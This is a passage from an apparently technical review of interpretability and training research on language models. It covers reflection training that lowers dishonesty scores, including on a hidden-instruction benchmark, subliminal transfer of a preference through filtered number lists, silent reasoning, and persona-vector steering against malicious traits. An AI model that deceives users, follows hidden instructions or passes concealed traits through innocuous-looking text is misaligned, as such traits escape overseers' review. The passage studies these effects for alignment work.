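| Mean dishonesty score | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| **Invented bug** | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| **Same, concepts removed** | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| **Hidden instruction** | 0.38 | 0.05 |
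| **Same, concepts removed** | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first benchmark, the removal undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and did not change the original model's score. This is good evidence that the implanted concepts caused most of the improvement.

The second reversal is weaker than it looks. Removing the concepts undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement, but it also made the original model worse by 0.10, so the concepts were already helping that model resist deceptive instructions. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, and by that measure the implanted concepts account for about a quarter of the gain. This estimate is rough because scores can't fall below zero.

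Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gain depends on concepts outside their word list or on changes that the lens doesn't show. The model may also have learned a more direct habit of refusing. Nearly all the improvement on this benchmark came from responses that refused the hidden instruction and told the user about it, which a model could learn to do without any concept of ethics being active.

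The main results don't include a copy trained on unrelated reflections. Training a copy to answer the same questions with remarks about, say, code style would show whether the ethical content mattered or just the practice of stopping to reflect. Removing vectors partly addresses this for the first benchmark, since the removal targeted only words about ethics and reflection. Removing the same number of unrelated vectors would still be a useful comparison.

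Training a model's explanations can also tie them more closely to the states behind its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The training explanations described the original model, and an extra term in the training objective kept the model's answers close to the original ones, though they still drifted a little. When this drift changed which explanation was correct, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases, although the training data contained no explanations of that behaviour.

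The researchers then patched states between pairs of questions. Patches that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions. Some correlation is inevitable, because a patch at a word that distinguishes the two questions will affect almost everything after it. The better evidence is that the correlation was only 0.53 in a model trained on the same explanations without the extra term.

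### Number lists that carry a preference

Training on text can change a model's internal states even when the text's meaning is unrelated to the change. In subliminal learning, one copy of a model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and writes lists of numbers. Researchers filter out anything that refers to cats and train a second copy, the student, on the lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

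Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this through the internal states. They measured the average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher and the average shift that training causes in the student, over the same prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{original}}(\text{cats}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

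$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\right]$$

The two shifts became more similar as training went on. In students trained on number lists that a teacher wrote under a neutral instruction, the similarity stayed at about 0.1. These students serve as a matched control, which the reflection experiment lacked.

The study also has the other two controls. The test questions are about favourite animals and do not resemble number lists. To remove the changed representation, the researchers replaced the student's component along $v_{\text{student}}$ with the original model's, a gentler change than setting it to zero. This removed over half of the trait behaviour. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model also produced the preference without any training.

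A model's internal state can therefore leave traces in text that no reader would notice, and training on that text can recreate the state. But the conditions are fairly narrow. The effect is weak between different models, and the preference transferred only when the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

### Removing the written steps

A more drastic approach is to remove the written reasoning entirely. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained models to write out their steps, then deleted a few more tokens from the beginning of the steps in each round of training. By the end, the models had to give the answer immediately.

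| Accuracy | Written steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication** | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| **GPT-2 Small, GSM8K** | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| **Mistral 7B, GSM8K** | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| **Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K** | 74% | 31% | 28% |

The method worked almost perfectly on multiplication, where every problem follows the same procedure. It worked less well on GSM8K's varied word problems, and in Phi-3 it hardly helped.

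Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what the removed steps leave behind. They used a network with only two layers, which solved every four-digit multiplication in the test after this training but fewer than 1% after training on answers alone. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry, each digit of the product depends on a running value:

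$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}.$$

For 12 × 34, the first value is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408. Probes could read these values far more accurately from the successful network than from the one trained on answers. The successful network's first layer paired digits and stored their products at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit.

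The researchers then trained the network's states directly, without written steps, by adding a training term that rewarded two attention heads for encoding $\hat c_k$. The network reached 99% accuracy, with a similar but not identical attention pattern. The written steps were therefore one way to get a useful intermediate value into the states, and training the states directly worked about as well.

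In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a four-layer network was trained to compute whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits was odd. Each stage of training replaced half of the remaining written steps with padding. The error jumped at each stage, then soon fell back to near zero as the network moved another level of the calculation into its hidden states.

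### Why similar states can work differently

Reverse-engineering a large model in this way is much harder, so researchers often compare states instead. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) does this with questions about cause and effect. The questions come in pairs with similar wording but opposite answers. For example, one might ask whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the other whether the monsoon causes both. One question from each pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, so a model that only matches wording will tend to get the test question wrong.

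They trained Llama-3.2-3B in three ways: on answers only, on full written steps, and with "implicit" training, which gradually stops counting errors in the steps. On one of the three test sets, the accuracies were 52.4%, 89.2% and 90.0%. They then compared the models' last-layer states at the end of the prompt, before any writing:

| Cosine similarity | Implicit and full steps | Implicit and answers only | Full steps and answers only |
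|---|---|---|---|
| **Common cause** | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Chain of causes** | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| **Common effect** | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the implicit model has internalised the reasoning, but there is a simpler explanation. Unlike Deng and colleagues, they left the steps in the training text, and the implicit model still writes steps before its answer at test time. The last-layer state at the end of the prompt determines the first word of the response, so two models about to write the same kind of reasoning should have similar states there, while a model about to write "Yes" or "No" should have a different one. Comparing the states at middle layers, or just before each model gives its answer, would be more informative.

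Even at a better position, two states with a cosine similarity of 0.89 could lead to opposite answers. Suppose two states of equal length are identical except that one part, with 6.5% of the squared length, points in opposite directions. Their similarity is $0.935 - 0.065 = 0.87$. In the J-lens experiments, a part of about that size had most of the influence on which concept the model named.

In other methods, the training itself makes the states similar. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with six vectors that it feeds back to itself. At the colon of "The answer is:", the training reduces the difference between the two states in every layer:

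$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \left|h^{\ell}_{\text{written}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{silent}}\right|.$$

With GPT-2 Small, the silent version solved 43.7% of GSM8K problems, compared with 44.1% for ordinary training on written steps and 19.1% for training on answers only. Matching the states clearly helped, but these results don't show that the six vectors serve the same function as the written steps.

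Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by removing the vectors at test time. In CODI models, accuracy fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic but stayed at 80.0% on problems about paths through a graph, so the same method had produced silent steps that mattered for only one of the tasks. They also trained a control model with fixed learned tokens in place of the feedback. Correct intermediate results on arithmetic were readable at the control's silent positions more often than at CODI's, yet the control solved only 26.4% of the problems.

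Silent steps may also be more useful in training than afterwards. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a chess model to reason silently, in vectors, and then rewarded it for good legal moves. Its share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but its moves were no closer to a chess engine's choices. Replacing the vectors with random noise of the same size made no difference before or after the reward training. The improvement was apparently in the weights, not in the content of the vectors. The study tested one model on one task, and playing a legal move may need little step-by-step reasoning.

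### Steering during fine-tuning

The opposite experiment changes the model's internal state during training and examines what the model writes afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a version of it in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to stop models from picking up unwanted character traits. They compute a steering vector from the model's answers with and without a trait, add it while training the model on data that would teach the trait, and remove it when training ends. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it.

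*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with answers full of malicious advice. It compared the method with a text version that puts a prompt asking for malicious behaviour before each training example. A language model scored the trait from 0 to 100.

| Protection during training | Trait score afterwards | Shift of the states towards the trait |
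|---|---|---|
| **None** | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| **Vector added to the state** | 33.3 | −7.0 |
| **Prompt added to the text** | 31.6 | +2.2 |

The vector and the prompt protected the model about equally well but left its states on opposite sides of the original model's. Similar behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee similar states, nor does the converse hold. The difference mattered when models that already had the trait were trained further on the same kind of data. The vector lowered their score by 61.0 points compared with unprotected training, while the prompts lowered it by only 0.7.

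A random vector of the same length left the score at 98% of its unprotected level, and a vector for flattery left it at 95%, so the protection depended on the vector's content. When the researchers forced the training signal to push the states away from the trait, the score after one round of training was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing the signal along a random direction had no such effect. But when they deleted the part of the signal that pushes away from the trait while steering, the score rose only from 23.6 to 43.2, so the vector must also protect the model in some other way.

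The protection isn't reliable for every trait. The score for inventing facts fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Stronger steering towards malice protected the model almost completely, but it also stopped the model from learning to write in capital letters, a harmless habit in the same data.

Changing a model's internal state can also alter behaviour that has little to do with the intended trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on answers with invented facts while adding the vector for inventing facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, even the strongest steering left the trait score at 77%, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The training data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the vector may have prevented much of that weakening.

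Some side effects are unwelcome. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering against flattery raised the success rate on the same benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9%, though results on another safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. The large drop in Qwen appeared in all three models. Tests of the target trait, general knowledge and coherence would not have detected it.
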